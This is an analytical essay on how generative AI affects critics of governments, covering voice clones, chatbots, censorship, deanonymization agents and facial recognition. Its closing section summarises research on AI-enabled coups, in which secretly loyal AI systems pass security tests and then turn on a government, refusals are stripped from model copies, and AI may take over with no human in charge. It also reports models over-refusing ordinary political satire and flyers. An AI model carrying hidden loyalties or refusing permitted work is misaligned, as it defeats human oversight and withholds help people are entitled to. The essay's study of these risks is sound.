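Imran Khan, a former prime minister of Pakistan, had been in jail since August 2023. Censors had banned him from radio and television, and his party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), could not hold public rallies. On 17 December, the party held an online rally and played a four-minute speech in his cloned voice over his photograph (Dawn, *Ex-PM Imran uses AI voice clone to campaign from jail*, 2023). Khan supplied notes, and his team used ElevenLabs software to turn them into speech.

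Business Recorder's *Imran Khan uses AI-crafted speech to call for votes* (2023) reports that the speech drew more than 1.4 million views on YouTube and tens of thousands of live listeners elsewhere. The monitoring group NetBlocks found that social media was restricted in Pakistan for seven hours, starting late that Sunday, according to DW's *Pakistani ex-PM Imran Khan uses AI 'voice clone' from jail* (2023).

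In February 2024 PTI won a plurality, and Khan's victory speech was delivered in his cloned voice. Fortune (2024) reported that two rival parties planned a coalition, and they went on to form the government. It is hard to credit the software with the votes, because Khan was already very popular and his supporters had several reasons to be angry. The cloned voice let him use a following he had built over decades, and an unknown activist without one would gain nothing from cloning her own voice.

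A party that teaches its supporters to accept a synthetic leader also takes a risk. A forger can fake a recording of Khan calling off a protest the night before it starts, and his imprisonment no longer gives supporters a reason to reject it.

The case of Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and President Erdoğan's main challenger, raises doubts about how much a cloned voice adds. Days after his arrest in March 2025, tens of thousands of people at a rally heard a short message from him that his party delivered with AI (Proto Thema's *Crowd for Imamoglu in Istanbul* (2025)). A year later, he was still in detention and on trial, with prosecutors seeking a sentence of 2,430 years. DW reports that someone read his message aloud at a rally then. Politicians have smuggled letters out of prison for centuries, and a colleague reading one aloud at a rally can achieve most of what the clone does there.

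The clone may matter more online, where a video of someone reading from a sheet of paper would struggle to get attention. Nazli (2026) reports in *Imamoglu, jailed challenger to Erdogan, given 3 minutes per criminal charge* that İmamoğlu aimed an AI-generated video at young voters in July 2026. Fayn's *Inside the trial of Istanbul Mayor Ekrem İmamoğlu* describes a ban on his image and voice on public transport and several blocks on his social media account. These measures work equally well against real and synthetic speech, so the authorities did not have to work out which of his messages were artificial.

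### Reading what nobody has time to read

Kenya's government proposed a large package of tax rises in 2024, and young people organised against it. In mid-June a developer released Finance Bill GPT, a chatbot that answered questions about individual clauses, such as how a rise in value-added tax would affect fuel prices. "Reading 300 pages is a lot of work," the developer wrote when he added a parliamentary committee's report to the chatbot. Semafor's *Kenyan protesters are using AI in their anti-government fight* (2024) reports that the chatbot also gave out lawmakers' phone numbers.

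Another chatbot, Corrupt Politicians GPT, gave users a chronological list of the scandals linked to any Kenyan politician they named, with details and outcomes. It drew on information from the web, according to Citizen Digital's *How custom ChatGPT tools became the new face of Kenyan civic education*. But a language model can invent a scandal, and a minister who finds one false entry can rightly complain about it and also use it to dismiss the true ones.

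President Ruto gave up the bill on 26 June, meeting the Kenyan protesters' original demand. Global Voices' *How Kenyans are using AI during protests* (2025) puts the shelved taxes at $2.67 billion and deaths in the unrest at more than 50. The people who risked being shot probably influenced Ruto more than any chatbot did. Chatbots may have helped some of them decide that opposing the bill was worth the risk, but nobody seems to have measured how many people used them.

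Journalists have a similar problem with leaks. Suppose a newsroom receives a million documents, of which 50 matter. At 30 seconds each, one reporter would need about 8,300 hours to look at them all, or roughly four years of full-time work. If a language model instead reads everything, finds 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the reporter has about 10,040 documents to look at, which takes 84 hours. At 500 tokens per document and $2 per million tokens, the price used earlier for harassment, the model's reading costs $1,000.

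The reporter still misses ten important documents, and one of them may have been the best. But without the model, she might have sampled a few thousand files and missed nearly all of them. Spies and companies can use the same method, but it may favour critics when the subject is official wrongdoing, because the minister already knows where his hidden company is and the people investigating him have to search for it.

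Newsrooms were using machines this way before chatbots became common. Reporters in Chicago trained a model to search police misconduct files for complaints relevant to missing-person cases, in an investigation that won a 2024 Pulitzer Prize. *The New York Times* trained one to spot the craters of 2,000-pound bombs in satellite images of southern Gaza. Both models were classifiers built for a single task, and people checked their results. Language models let newsrooms without a programmer run such searches, which is probably the larger gain for small outlets. They can also translate, although the quality varies with the language. In Kenya, which has 68 languages, volunteers still made many of the videos and sign-language explanations of the finance bill themselves.

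Journalists who send leaked documents to a company's chatbot put them on that company's servers, where a court or a hacker could reach them. A careful newsroom will instead run an open-weight model on its own computer, but then it has to accept whatever the model's developer trained into it.

### Does cheap production help outsiders more?

Suppose that a group can make *P* videos a month and has the followers, channels or airtime to get *D* of them seen. The number that people see is the smaller of the two, or

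min(P, D).

Suppose a ministry can produce 1,000 pieces of content and place up to 1,000, while an activist group can produce 10 and place up to 12. If AI lets each produce 10,000, the ministry still places 1,000 and the activists place 12 instead of 10. Those who say cheap tools favour outsiders are right, since the activists gain 20% and the ministry gains nothing. But the ministry's lead shrinks only from 990 to 988, so it is also true that production was never the critics' main problem.

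Outsiders gain much more from generative AI when they already have an audience but lack material to give it. Khan's party had millions of followers, but its leader could not speak to them. Kenyans were ready to share an explanation of the finance bill, but few had time to write one. The Belarusian exiles gained less because state censorship kept their audience small, however much they produced.

Much of a successful campaign consists of distribution, as figures from Kenya show. According to Global Voices, the Kenyan firm NENDO analysed 25 million posts about the protests and found that only 2.8% were original, while almost 90% were retweets. Even if AI had written all of the roughly 700,000 original posts, people would still have had to share them about 22 million times. Volunteers organised much of that sharing through chains on X and WhatsApp. Researchers also found networks of suspicious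 or paid accounts that pushed pro-government hashtags, often posting identical text and AI-generated images within minutes of one another.

*D* can also change. When everyone publishes more, each item probably gets less attention, and a group that depends on strangers' feeds has more to lose than a state broadcaster with a fixed evening slot. The saving would then hurt some of the people it was supposed to help. But the calculation leaves out groups that could make nothing at all before. For a village association that can now produce a readable complaint in the official language, one complaint may be enough if it reaches the right judge.

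### Models that refuse or repeat official lines

Critics who use a language model also depend on what it will write. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four models from China refused between 10% (ChatGLM) and 60% (BaiChuan) of the time, with DeepSeek at about 36%, while the American models refused between 0 and 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive subjects, which is hard to explain if the Chinese models were simply less capable. One Chinese model wrongly described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

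Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals, but Chinese rules do require companies to restrict such content. In a later experiment, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models identical requests set in China, a foreign country or a fictional one. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. They were also more reluctant to help people organise than to help them criticise, even when the planned event was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media censorship similarly found that officials tolerated complaints more readily than anything that could bring a crowd together.

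American models can show a similar pattern. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models in March 2026 for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Türkiye) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, while the other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) do not. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones, with large differences between models.

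| Model | Refusals, restrictive places | Refusals, permissive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The Board sent its requests in English from Australia, where none of these laws apply, but Gemini 3 Pro still cited Thailand's ban on insulting the king. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping. In one refusal it wrote that it would not make one about "any other political leader", but it made all five requested against Donald Trump. Most models also refused limericks less often than flyers.

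The cause is unclear. A developer may have trained a model to avoid content that could endanger the user, or the model may have learned caution from its training texts. National law can't be the whole explanation, because requests about Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. An earlier study, *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), used existing censored or controversial content and found that the country concerned had no effect on refusals. Developers change their models often, so these percentages may soon be out of date.

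A refusal probably does little to hinder a determined activist. She can try another model, such as Grok, or write a flyer herself. Liu and colleagues found that the strictest models were not the hardest to get around. Refusals are what Roberts calls friction, which stops casual users and inconveniences the rest.

Slanted answers are more worrying, because a user may never notice them. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how state media can get into a model, and ‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the method. The researchers found more than three million Chinese-language state media documents in an open training dataset. They then trained Meta's Llama 2 further on 6,400 state-scripted news examples, and it gave a more Beijing-friendly answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time. Commercial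 models answered questions about Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English in 69 to 88% of comparisons.

One of the researchers, Messing, repeated the work on current models in 38 countries. The less press freedom a country had, the more answers in its main language favoured its government compared with answers in English. The correlation was −0.89, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. The slant is therefore likely to be worst for people who live under censorship and read no English, who also have the fewest ways to check an answer.

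The newsroom with the leak could keep its documents private by using an open-weight model, but Liu and colleagues found the extra caution about China in those models too. These studies tested questions and requests, not document searches, so it is unknown whether such a model would overlook a file about a Chinese official. Reporters could test this by hiding a few known documents in the pile and checking whether the model flags them.

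### Blocked networks and arrests

Governments can also cut critics off from the tools. China has blocked ChatGPT since February 2023. During Kenya's protests, mobile data speeds in three cities fell by nearly 40% one day after the communications authority promised not to restrict the internet. In 2026, a shutdown in Iran kept most people offline for 88 days (Hendrix, 2026, *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet*). A ministry loses much less from a blocked network than its critics do, because it can still broadcast.

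Dependence on private companies can occasionally hurt a government too. Venezuela's authorities used the app VenApp to collect the names and locations of opposition figures and election witnesses. Large numbers of Venezuelans abroad reported the app, and it disappeared from Google's and Apple's app stores.

AI can make criticism easier to produce, but it does not protect critics from prosecution or violence. Kenyan prosecutors charged the software engineer Rose Njeri under the cybercrime law for building a tool that sent automated objections to Parliament's finance committee. Global Voices also reports that abductors tortured the student activist Billy Mwangi over an AI-generated satire of President Ruto, one of at least 82 such incidents that human rights monitors documented.

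### When a movement's supporters post fakes

Iranian authorities killed thousands of people while putting down protests in January 2026. Plenty of genuine footage existed, but supporters and strangers added AI-made videos. The National's *Fake AI videos of Iran protests fill void left by internet shutdown* (2026) describes one AI-made clip of a woman smashing a vehicle of the Basij, a paramilitary force, and another of protesters putting up a sign for "Trump Street". One real stunt of that sort had been reported. The company NewsGuard said users were posting AI videos to make such acts look nationwide.

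Full Fact's *Fake image of people cleaning blood off street in Iran shared online* concluded that AI had very likely made a picture that people had shared thousands of times. Whoever made it may have wanted to honour the dead, but every exposed fake gave defenders of the government an example to point to. Global Voices' *Iran’s internet blackout as media event* (2026) reports that these defenders were already calling real videos of the killings "fake", "old" or AI-generated, even though independent investigators had verified the footage.

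Some government opponents then made the same accusation. After the strike on the school in Minab, Iran's foreign minister posted a genuine photograph of rows of small graves, and opposition accounts in the diaspora called it AI-generated. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) argue in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that the victims' families had to prove that their grief was real. An opposition that dismisses real evidence of children's deaths will also find it harder to be believed when it reports killings by its own government.

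The damage can reach people who have never used AI. Saeed Ismail, a displaced 22-year-old from northern Gaza, went online to raise money for food. Users of the social network Bluesky decided he was AI-generated because the English embroidery on his blanket was garbled, which is common on cheap textiles. He spent hours arguing that he was real. The Venezuelan journalists avoided some of this trouble by saying at once that their presenters were artificial and naming the outlets behind them, but Ismail had no outlet to vouch for him.

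## Do governments with more AI become harder to oppose?

Language models can read a million leaked documents for a newsroom or a million posts for a police force. Reading at this scale may help incumbents more than fabrication does, because a fake works only if people see it, while an official can use a list of people planning a protest without anyone else seeing it.

Officials can also tolerate errors that reporters can't. Suppose 100 posts in a million call for a protest, and a model finds 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the other posts. It flags about 10,090 posts, and fewer than 1% of them call for a protest. A censor can delete them all without checking, at least until enough people notice and get angry, whereas a reporter would have to check them all before publishing anything.

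### Machines that read for the censor

The best overview of AI censorship in China is *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which the Australian government founded as an independent think tank. The study concludes that AI now does much of the country's online censorship. Automated systems scan text, images, sound and video, and delete banned material within seconds. Where deletion would attract attention, ranking algorithms can push a post down the search results or show it to fewer people.

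Private companies do most of the censorship in China. The law makes platforms responsible for what their users post, so even a small forum needs a censor. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell their own censorship tools to other platforms, and competition among them makes compliance cheaper. The government sets the limits of acceptable speech, and the industry pays much of the cost of enforcing them.

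AI censorship still relies on people. Baidu's system sorts material into high-risk and standard queues, then passes satire, coded language and other difficult cases to human reviewers. Ryan and colleagues examined more than 100 job advertisements for reviewers, some of which asked for "political acumen". They also cite the Open Technology Fund's finding that more than 3,000 recruitment companies helped supply such staff in 2025. They think AI has made censorship faster, larger in scale and subtler without transforming it, although they expect the need for reviewers to shrink.

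Their evidence comes largely from procurement documents, company filings and advertisements, which show what is for sale more reliably than how well it works. The company Eefung, for example, claims its tool makes writing public-opinion reports more than ten times as efficient. Much of the industry also predates generative AI. Keyword filters and older classifiers can already catch a banned slogan, so a language model adds most where the meaning depends on context.

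Generative AI may help governments even more with monitoring languages that few censors can read. Ryan and colleagues report that the Chinese government is developing, and in some cases testing, models to monitor Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Commercial models handle most of these languages too poorly because the markets are too small to repay the cost of improving them, so the state is paying for the work itself. A Tibetan speaker might lose whatever protection she had when few officials could understand her voice messages. The government also wants to use the technology on the same groups in other countries.

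### What officials asked ChatGPT for

OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes accounts, probably Chinese, that used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a monitoring tool. According to the pitches, the tool read posts on X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms, looked for calls to demonstrate about human rights in China, and passed them to the Chinese authorities. The operators also had ChatGPT proofread a claim that their findings had reached embassies and intelligence agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not verify any of these claims.

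The tool's code mostly named a small version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, to do the reading. OpenAI could ban the people who asked for help with the code, but neither company could switch off a copy of Llama on someone else's computer.

Later users asked for help with more ambitious plans. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes one user who wanted project plans for a "probe" to scan six social media platforms, including X and TikTok, for political, ethnic and religious content. Another, probably connected to a government body, wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. Other users asked ChatGPT who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. It returned only public information, which answered neither question.

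OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes users whose vocabulary resembled that of Chinese police. They asked ChatGPT to assess the risks from protests and petitioners, and to provide a concept for a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", analyse their videos and send alerts. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but none on collecting it.

These cases are weaker evidence than they may seem. Someone who asks a foreign chatbot to draft a proposal may not have a working system, and OpenAI says the 2025 cases look like individuals using ChatGPT rather than institutions adopting it. OpenAI also uses such findings to argue for "democratic AI", so it has a reason to emphasise Chinese abuses. Investigators have published less about other governments, so these cases don't show that China is unusual in wanting these tools.

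They do show which complementary assets matter. The proposed travel system would need bookings and police files that no activist could obtain. In February 2026, OpenAI published reports on harassing dissidents by the user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user described hundreds of staff and Chinese models running on local computers. One report covered the arrest and interrogation of a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. In another case, plain-clothes officers put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. A dissident who identified one of those officers could publish his name but could not have him arrested.

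### Putting a name to an anonymous account

Many critics in repressive countries rely on anonymity, which has survived partly because identifying one person took a skilled investigator hours. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed names, links and other direct identifiers from summaries of the users' posts, then asked an agent with web access to identify each person.

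The agent named 226 people (67%) correctly and 25 incorrectly, so about nine in ten of the names it gave were right. It gave no answer for almost all the others. Each profile cost $1 to $4.

These users were much easier to identify than most anonymous critics would be. They had never tried to hide, so their posts were full of true details about their work and interests. A second test, closer to real conditions, used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. It seems to have identified nine correctly and two incorrectly, though the researchers had no answer key and had to judge the matches themselves. Scientists are also easier to identify than, for example, a factory worker complaining about a mayor, because they have published papers.

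In other tests, the researchers compared language models with an older method, allowing only one wrong match in a hundred. The older method linked 0.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, while the language models linked 45.1%. When the researchers split Reddit users' activity across different film forums and tried to match the halves, the language models matched only 2.8% of users and the older method matched none. A critic's risk of being identified therefore depends heavily on how much she reveals about herself.

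A police force might still try the method on everyone. Checking 10,000 anonymous accounts at $4 each would cost $40,000. If the agent identified only 5% of these more careful users, it would name 500 people correctly. Lermen and colleagues expect wrong guesses to be no more common on real accounts than in their tests. At the rate in the Hacker News test, 25 wrong guesses for 338 users, the agent would also name about 740 wrong people, so most of the names would be false.

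A list like that is a poor basis for a warrant, but police who don't need one can question all 1,240 people, and the innocent ones suffer most of the harm from the agent's mistakes. Even users the agent could never identify may post less once they hear about the interrogations.

Critics could use the same method to unmask an anonymous troll or a secret policeman. That would be useful in Guatemala, where the account ¡Yes, Master! has threatened the Zamora family. But ministers already act under their own names, so the people most exposed on the government's side are those who do its covert work.

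### Facial recognition and protests in China

None of this shows that monitoring reduces opposition. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) offer the strongest evidence on that point in *AI-tocracy*, although it concerns facial recognition rather than generative AI. They used GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports, to find 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. They could then track unrest and purchases by quarter in each prefecture, an area smaller than a province.

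They first asked whether unrest leads the police to buy AI. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, police purchases of AI there were about 0.2 standard deviations higher in the next quarter. But something else might cause both. A fast-growing city, for example, could have both more protests and more money for equipment.

Beraja and colleagues therefore looked for unrest that depended on the weather. Weather can make people more or less likely to protest, but the police are unlikely to buy facial-recognition software because of the weather itself. Local weather alone predicted unrest poorly, since on many days nobody was planning to protest anywhere, so they combined it with whether unrest had broken out elsewhere in China on the same day, a sign that people were ready to act. Unrest predicted this way was also followed by more purchases, and the estimate rose to between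 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

Their second question was whether the equipment reduces later unrest. They could not simply compare prefectures that had a lot of it with those that had little, because the police buy most where unrest is common. That comparison might make facial recognition look like a cause of protest. Instead they asked whether weather that favours unrest had less effect in places that had already bought more. Their main estimate of the weather's effect is roughly

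0.92 − 0.23 × *A*,

where *A* is how far the prefecture's earlier purchases exceed the average, in standard deviations. At the average, a one-standard-deviation rise in favourable weather raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more facial recognition, it raises unrest by 0.69, a quarter less. The reduction was more than half when the police had bought surveillance cameras as well, while cameras alone did not reduce unrest. Police forces also hired fewer people in the year after they bought the software, and gave more of the new recruits desk jobs.

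Although the weather is close to random, police forces do not buy facial recognition at random, and a force that buys it may also recruit more informants or handle complaints better. To test for such differences, the researchers looked at facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and banks, and found no significant effect on unrest. They also found that past unrest did not change how a prefecture responded to the weather.

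These checks make the causal interpretation more plausible but do not prove it. The main estimate is significant only at the 10% level, although it reaches the 5% level with some sets of controls. The difference between police and other purchases also appears not to be significant at the 5% level, based on a rough calculation that treats the two estimates as independent. The measure of unrest could be misleading, because police who control a town more tightly may also keep its protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest, and that protests, demands and threats show similar patterns even though some are more sensitive than others.

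The companies benefited as well. Companies that won their first security contract after a period of unrest produced about 49% more software within two years, and their chance of starting to export tripled. Other governments can then buy technology that Chinese police helped to fund. The term "AI-tocracy" refers to this cycle, in which spending on repression funds innovation that makes repression more effective. The researchers do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

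The results apply only partly to generative AI. The data end before ChatGPT existed, and facial recognition matches faces to names rather than producing text or images. Facial recognition also depends on street cameras and identity records that only the state has, so critics gain almost nothing from it, whereas both sides can use a language model. The closest parallel in generative AI is a model that reads private messages for the police. With it, the police might even stop a protest earlier than they could with cameras, while people are still deciding whether to go. The study offers little guidance on deepfakes or machine-written propaganda.

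### What the international indices measure

If AI of any kind were making governments much harder to oppose, international measures of freedom might be falling. *Freedom on the Net*, a yearly survey by Freedom House, scores countries out of 100 using 21 questions about internet access, censorship and users' rights. The 2026 edition, which covers June 2025 to May 2026, reports the 16th yearly decline in a row. Freedom House's broader survey, *Freedom in the World*, has recorded declines for 20 years in a row, according to its *After 20 Years Global Decline These Basic Freedoms Have Been Hit Hardest*.

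| Survey | Countries that got worse | Countries that improved |
|---|---|---|
| *Freedom on the Net* 2025 | 27 of 72 | 17 of 72 |
| *Freedom on the Net* 2026 | 16 of 38 | 8 of 38 |
| *Freedom in the World* 2026 | 54 | 35 |

Generative AI is a poor explanation for the trend, because 12 of the 16 declines in internet freedom appeared in editions published before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In *Freedom in the World*, average scores have fallen over two decades by 15% for media freedom and 17% for personal expression. Generative AI could have made the recent declines worse, but the fact that scores kept falling doesn't show that it did.

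The events behind the 2026 results mostly involved older methods. While putting down the January protests, Iran's rulers imprisoned around 50,000 people and imposed a near-total internet shutdown for 20 days. Another shutdown began after the United States and Israel attacked in February and lasted 88 days, the longest national shutdown the survey has recorded. By May, providers were selling access to the global internet at five times the usual price to customers who agreed to surveillance.

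Russia and Kyrgyzstan gained more control over internet providers. Russia listed approved services, including state media and a state-owned messaging app, that providers should keep running during shutdowns. A later law lets Russia's security service order a shutdown whenever the president issues a decree. Kyrgyzstan sent all international traffic through one state company, which makes that traffic much easier to watch or block.

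Age checks could weaken anonymity more than the AI agents that Lermen and colleagues tested. By June 2026, ten of the 38 countries had proposed, passed or introduced such checks for social media or other non-pornographic material. Many of these laws are meant to protect children, but the checks often require a face scan or an identity document. A bill that Türkiye's parliament passed in April would run the checks through a government identity system. This would in effect connect every social media account to a real name, so the government would not need AI to identify someone who had insulted the president.

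The 2026 edition covers AI mainly through laws on AI-generated content, including those in India and Mexico, and a general concern that models reinforce censorship in countries such as Russia and China. Governments might already be using language models to monitor people even if the survey finds little sign of it, because news outlets do not report protests that never happened.

### When a better score may mean tighter control

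These measures are hard to interpret, as counts of internet shutdowns show. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Internet Freedom Under Threat* reports that the organisation Access Now counted 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, the most since its records began in 2016. The figures leave out some countries, such as China and North Korea, where permanent controls make separate shutdowns hard to count.

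A shutdown can be a sign of weakness as well as strength. It disrupts banks, businesses and the government's own supporters, so a ruler who could find and stop opposition organisers might prefer to leave the network running. If language models made that possible, a country could have fewer shutdowns even as opposition became harder.

Freedom House has also changed how it compiles *Freedom on the Net*. It lost its US government funding and, as Tech Policy Press' *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year* reports, had to end its long-standing contracts with researchers. The 2026 edition leaves out 34 countries that the previous one covered. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that staff wrote summaries for the edition and consulted outside experts on only some countries. The share of countries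 where internet freedom declined rose from 37.5% to 42%, but the two editions cover different sets of countries, so the increase may not reflect a real change.

Press freedom has had a similar long decline. According to Reporters Without Borders' *2026 RSF Index* (2026), the average score of the 180 countries and territories is the lowest in the index's 25 years. The two worst categories now include 52.2% of them, up from 13.7% in 2002, though a change of method in 2022 makes this comparison approximate. Laws affecting journalism worsened in 110 countries over the past year, more than any of the other four areas the index measures. Reporters Without Borders puts much of the blame on national security laws. It also points to wars, murders by criminal gangs and American cuts to broadcasters such as Voice of America.

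Large improvements in press and internet freedom tend to follow the fall of a ruler. Syria rose 36 places in the press freedom index after Bashar al-Assad lost power in December 2024. Bangladesh made the biggest gain in *Freedom on the Net* two years in a row after an uprising removed Sheikh Hasina in August 2024. It has also had its first year without an internet shutdown since 2016. But in May 2026, more than 280 journalists there faced politically motivated charges, many over coverage that seemed too favourable to Hasina's party. Even so, both countries' scores depended far more on who governed than on what technology was available.

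### Does digital repression keep rulers in power?

Hasina's government had censored and surveilled people extensively for more than a decade, and it cut the internet during the uprising that removed it from power. Iran's government imposed longer shutdowns, used much more violence, and survived its protests. We cannot tell from two cases what the technology contributed to either result.

It is hard to tell from comparing countries whether digital repression helps governments survive. Rulers in the greatest danger have the most reason to censor and spy, and many of them fall anyway, which can make repression look useless. It can also look more effective than it is, because rich and well-organised states can afford the best equipment and might last longer even without it. These errors work in opposite directions, so a simple correlation between digital repression and survival could even have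 the wrong sign.

Beraja and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by using the weather, but they measured local unrest, not whether a government survived. The average prefecture had about 2.4 recorded events per quarter, few of which can have threatened the leadership in Beijing. Some unrest may help the central government, because reports of it reveal which local officials are failing. If facial recognition stops people from protesting about a corrupt mayor, Beijing may learn of the problem later, when it is more serious. A model that summarises complaints could give Beijing that information without anyone having to protest, and this may be how language models would help an authoritarian government most.

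### A study that could isolate generative AI

Researchers will probably never be able to use yearly country scores to separate the effect of generative AI from everything else. Capable models became available almost everywhere within a few years, so there is no obvious comparison group of countries without them. Countries that block foreign chatbots are a poor comparison because their governments were already unusually repressive.

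Differences between languages offer a better comparison. Models become good at some languages years before others, often because of how much text is available and how many customers a developer expects. These reasons have little to do with whether speakers of a language are about to protest. Researchers could compare people within one country before and after models learned to handle one group's language, using as a control another group whose language the models still handled badly. They would calculate

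(change in the first group) − (change in the second group).

Suppose yearly arrests over online posts rise from 10 to 16 per million people in the first group and from 10 to 13 in the second. The better model would account for three of the six additional arrests if arrests would otherwise have risen equally in both groups. Researchers would have to exclude the models that China is building for Uyghur and Tibetan, because the state chose those languages to control their speakers.

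Critics who speak the first language can also use the improved model, so the study should count the investigations they publish and the protests they manage to hold, as well as arrests. If both arrests and investigations rose, the study would also have to measure whether the additional reporting had any effect on the officials it exposed.

A second study could repeat the work of Beraja and colleagues using police contracts for language models signed since 2022. It would test whether favourable weather increases protest less where the police have bought these systems, which would help separate the effect of monitoring from the effects of other uses of generative AI. The study would need governments to keep publishing their contracts, and a record of protests that the same systems could not censor. Exile groups, defence lawyers and satellite images might supply part of that record, but coverage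 would probably be thinnest in communities whose languages have few speakers, where the technology could make the most difference.

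## What does this imply for scenarios of extreme power concentration?

Every government described so far needs people to carry out its orders. Police detain reporters, officials write propaganda, and prosecutors file charges. Power is concentrated when one person or small group can act without effective checks, and the need for so many helpers is one of the oldest checks. Two accounts published in 2025 describe how AI could remove that check, either through a sudden seizure of power or through a slow process that nobody plans.

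### Coups without accomplices

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) describe how a small group could seize power suddenly. A coup normally needs soldiers to move, officials to obey the new rulers and most other people not to resist, and any of these groups can refuse. Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI systems more capable than people would make these refusals matter much less. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could secretly train systems to serve him, and military robots running on them might pass every security test before turning on the government. A few people in a company or ministry could also keep exclusive access to a system far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

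AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, begins with how people stage a coup without AI, because the argument depends on what plotters have needed until now. Journalists, whistleblowers and dissidents can interfere with a coup by exposing the plan, creating consequences for the plotters, and letting opponents know that others object too.

Whether a plot is exposed depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose that each person involved has a 1% chance of revealing it, and that they decide independently. The plot would have a less than 1% chance of staying secret with 500 people (0.99^500), and an 82% chance with 20. These figures are only illustrative, because real plotters choose accomplices they trust, and one defection may encourage another. But replacing 480 of the 500 people with software would protect the secret far better than any smear campaign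 against the reporters who might receive a leak.

AI systems could refuse as well, and Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train them not to help with coups. This could be a strong protection, but 10,000 copies of one model are less likely than 10,000 people to include a whistleblower, because the copies will mostly make the same decision. Someone who finds a way to remove the refusal from one copy can also remove it from the rest.

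People usually penalize a plot to seize power through strikes, prosecutions, sanctions or funding cuts. These work much less well once the plotters no longer depend on workers, courts and legislators. Outsiders would also struggle to detect an AI model's secret loyalty, which isn't visible the way tanks leaving a barracks are, so the public would depend on a few engineers and auditors inside the company to find it. Davidson and his co-authors propose remedies that give more people a chance to notice something wrong, including audits for hidden loyalties, access to the best systems for several parties, and more than one supplier for military AI.

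Someone who relies on AI to seize power has to trust it. If the AI turned out to have its own goals, few people would be left who could restrain it, and the takeover might end with no human in charge. A careful plotter might therefore keep more human helpers than the scenario assumes, and any of them could reveal the plot.

### Power that nobody seizes

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. They argue that governments, economies and cultures have served people tolerably well largely because they needed people to function. A government needs people to earn the money it taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. Kulveit and colleagues think this everyday dependence may matter even more than elections.

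AI could end governments' dependence on their citizens even if nobody wanted it to. Companies would adopt AI to keep up with competitors, and governments to keep up with other governments. If AI systems came to do most of the work, a government would draw its taxes from AI profits and have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. An automated police force would not refuse to fire on a crowd and might predict unrest and stop it early, so people could no longer threaten revolution as a last resort.

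The best existing comparison is the rentier state, whose government is funded largely by oil or similar income. Such governments need their citizens' taxes less and can afford to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. The comparison supports the idea that power can become more concentrated when a government depends less on its citizens, but it doesn't show that this is inevitable. Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong parties, courts and newspapers. If the same holds for AI, the strength of a country's critics before automation may strongly affect how concentrated power becomes afterward.

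Under extreme power concentration, critics might be as free as ever and still lose their influence. Elections and oversight boards could continue, and a newspaper could print a minister's secrets every morning, but its readers could not put pressure on the minister by striking or withholding taxes, because the minister would no longer need their labor or their money. Measures of press freedom would not show this loss of influence.

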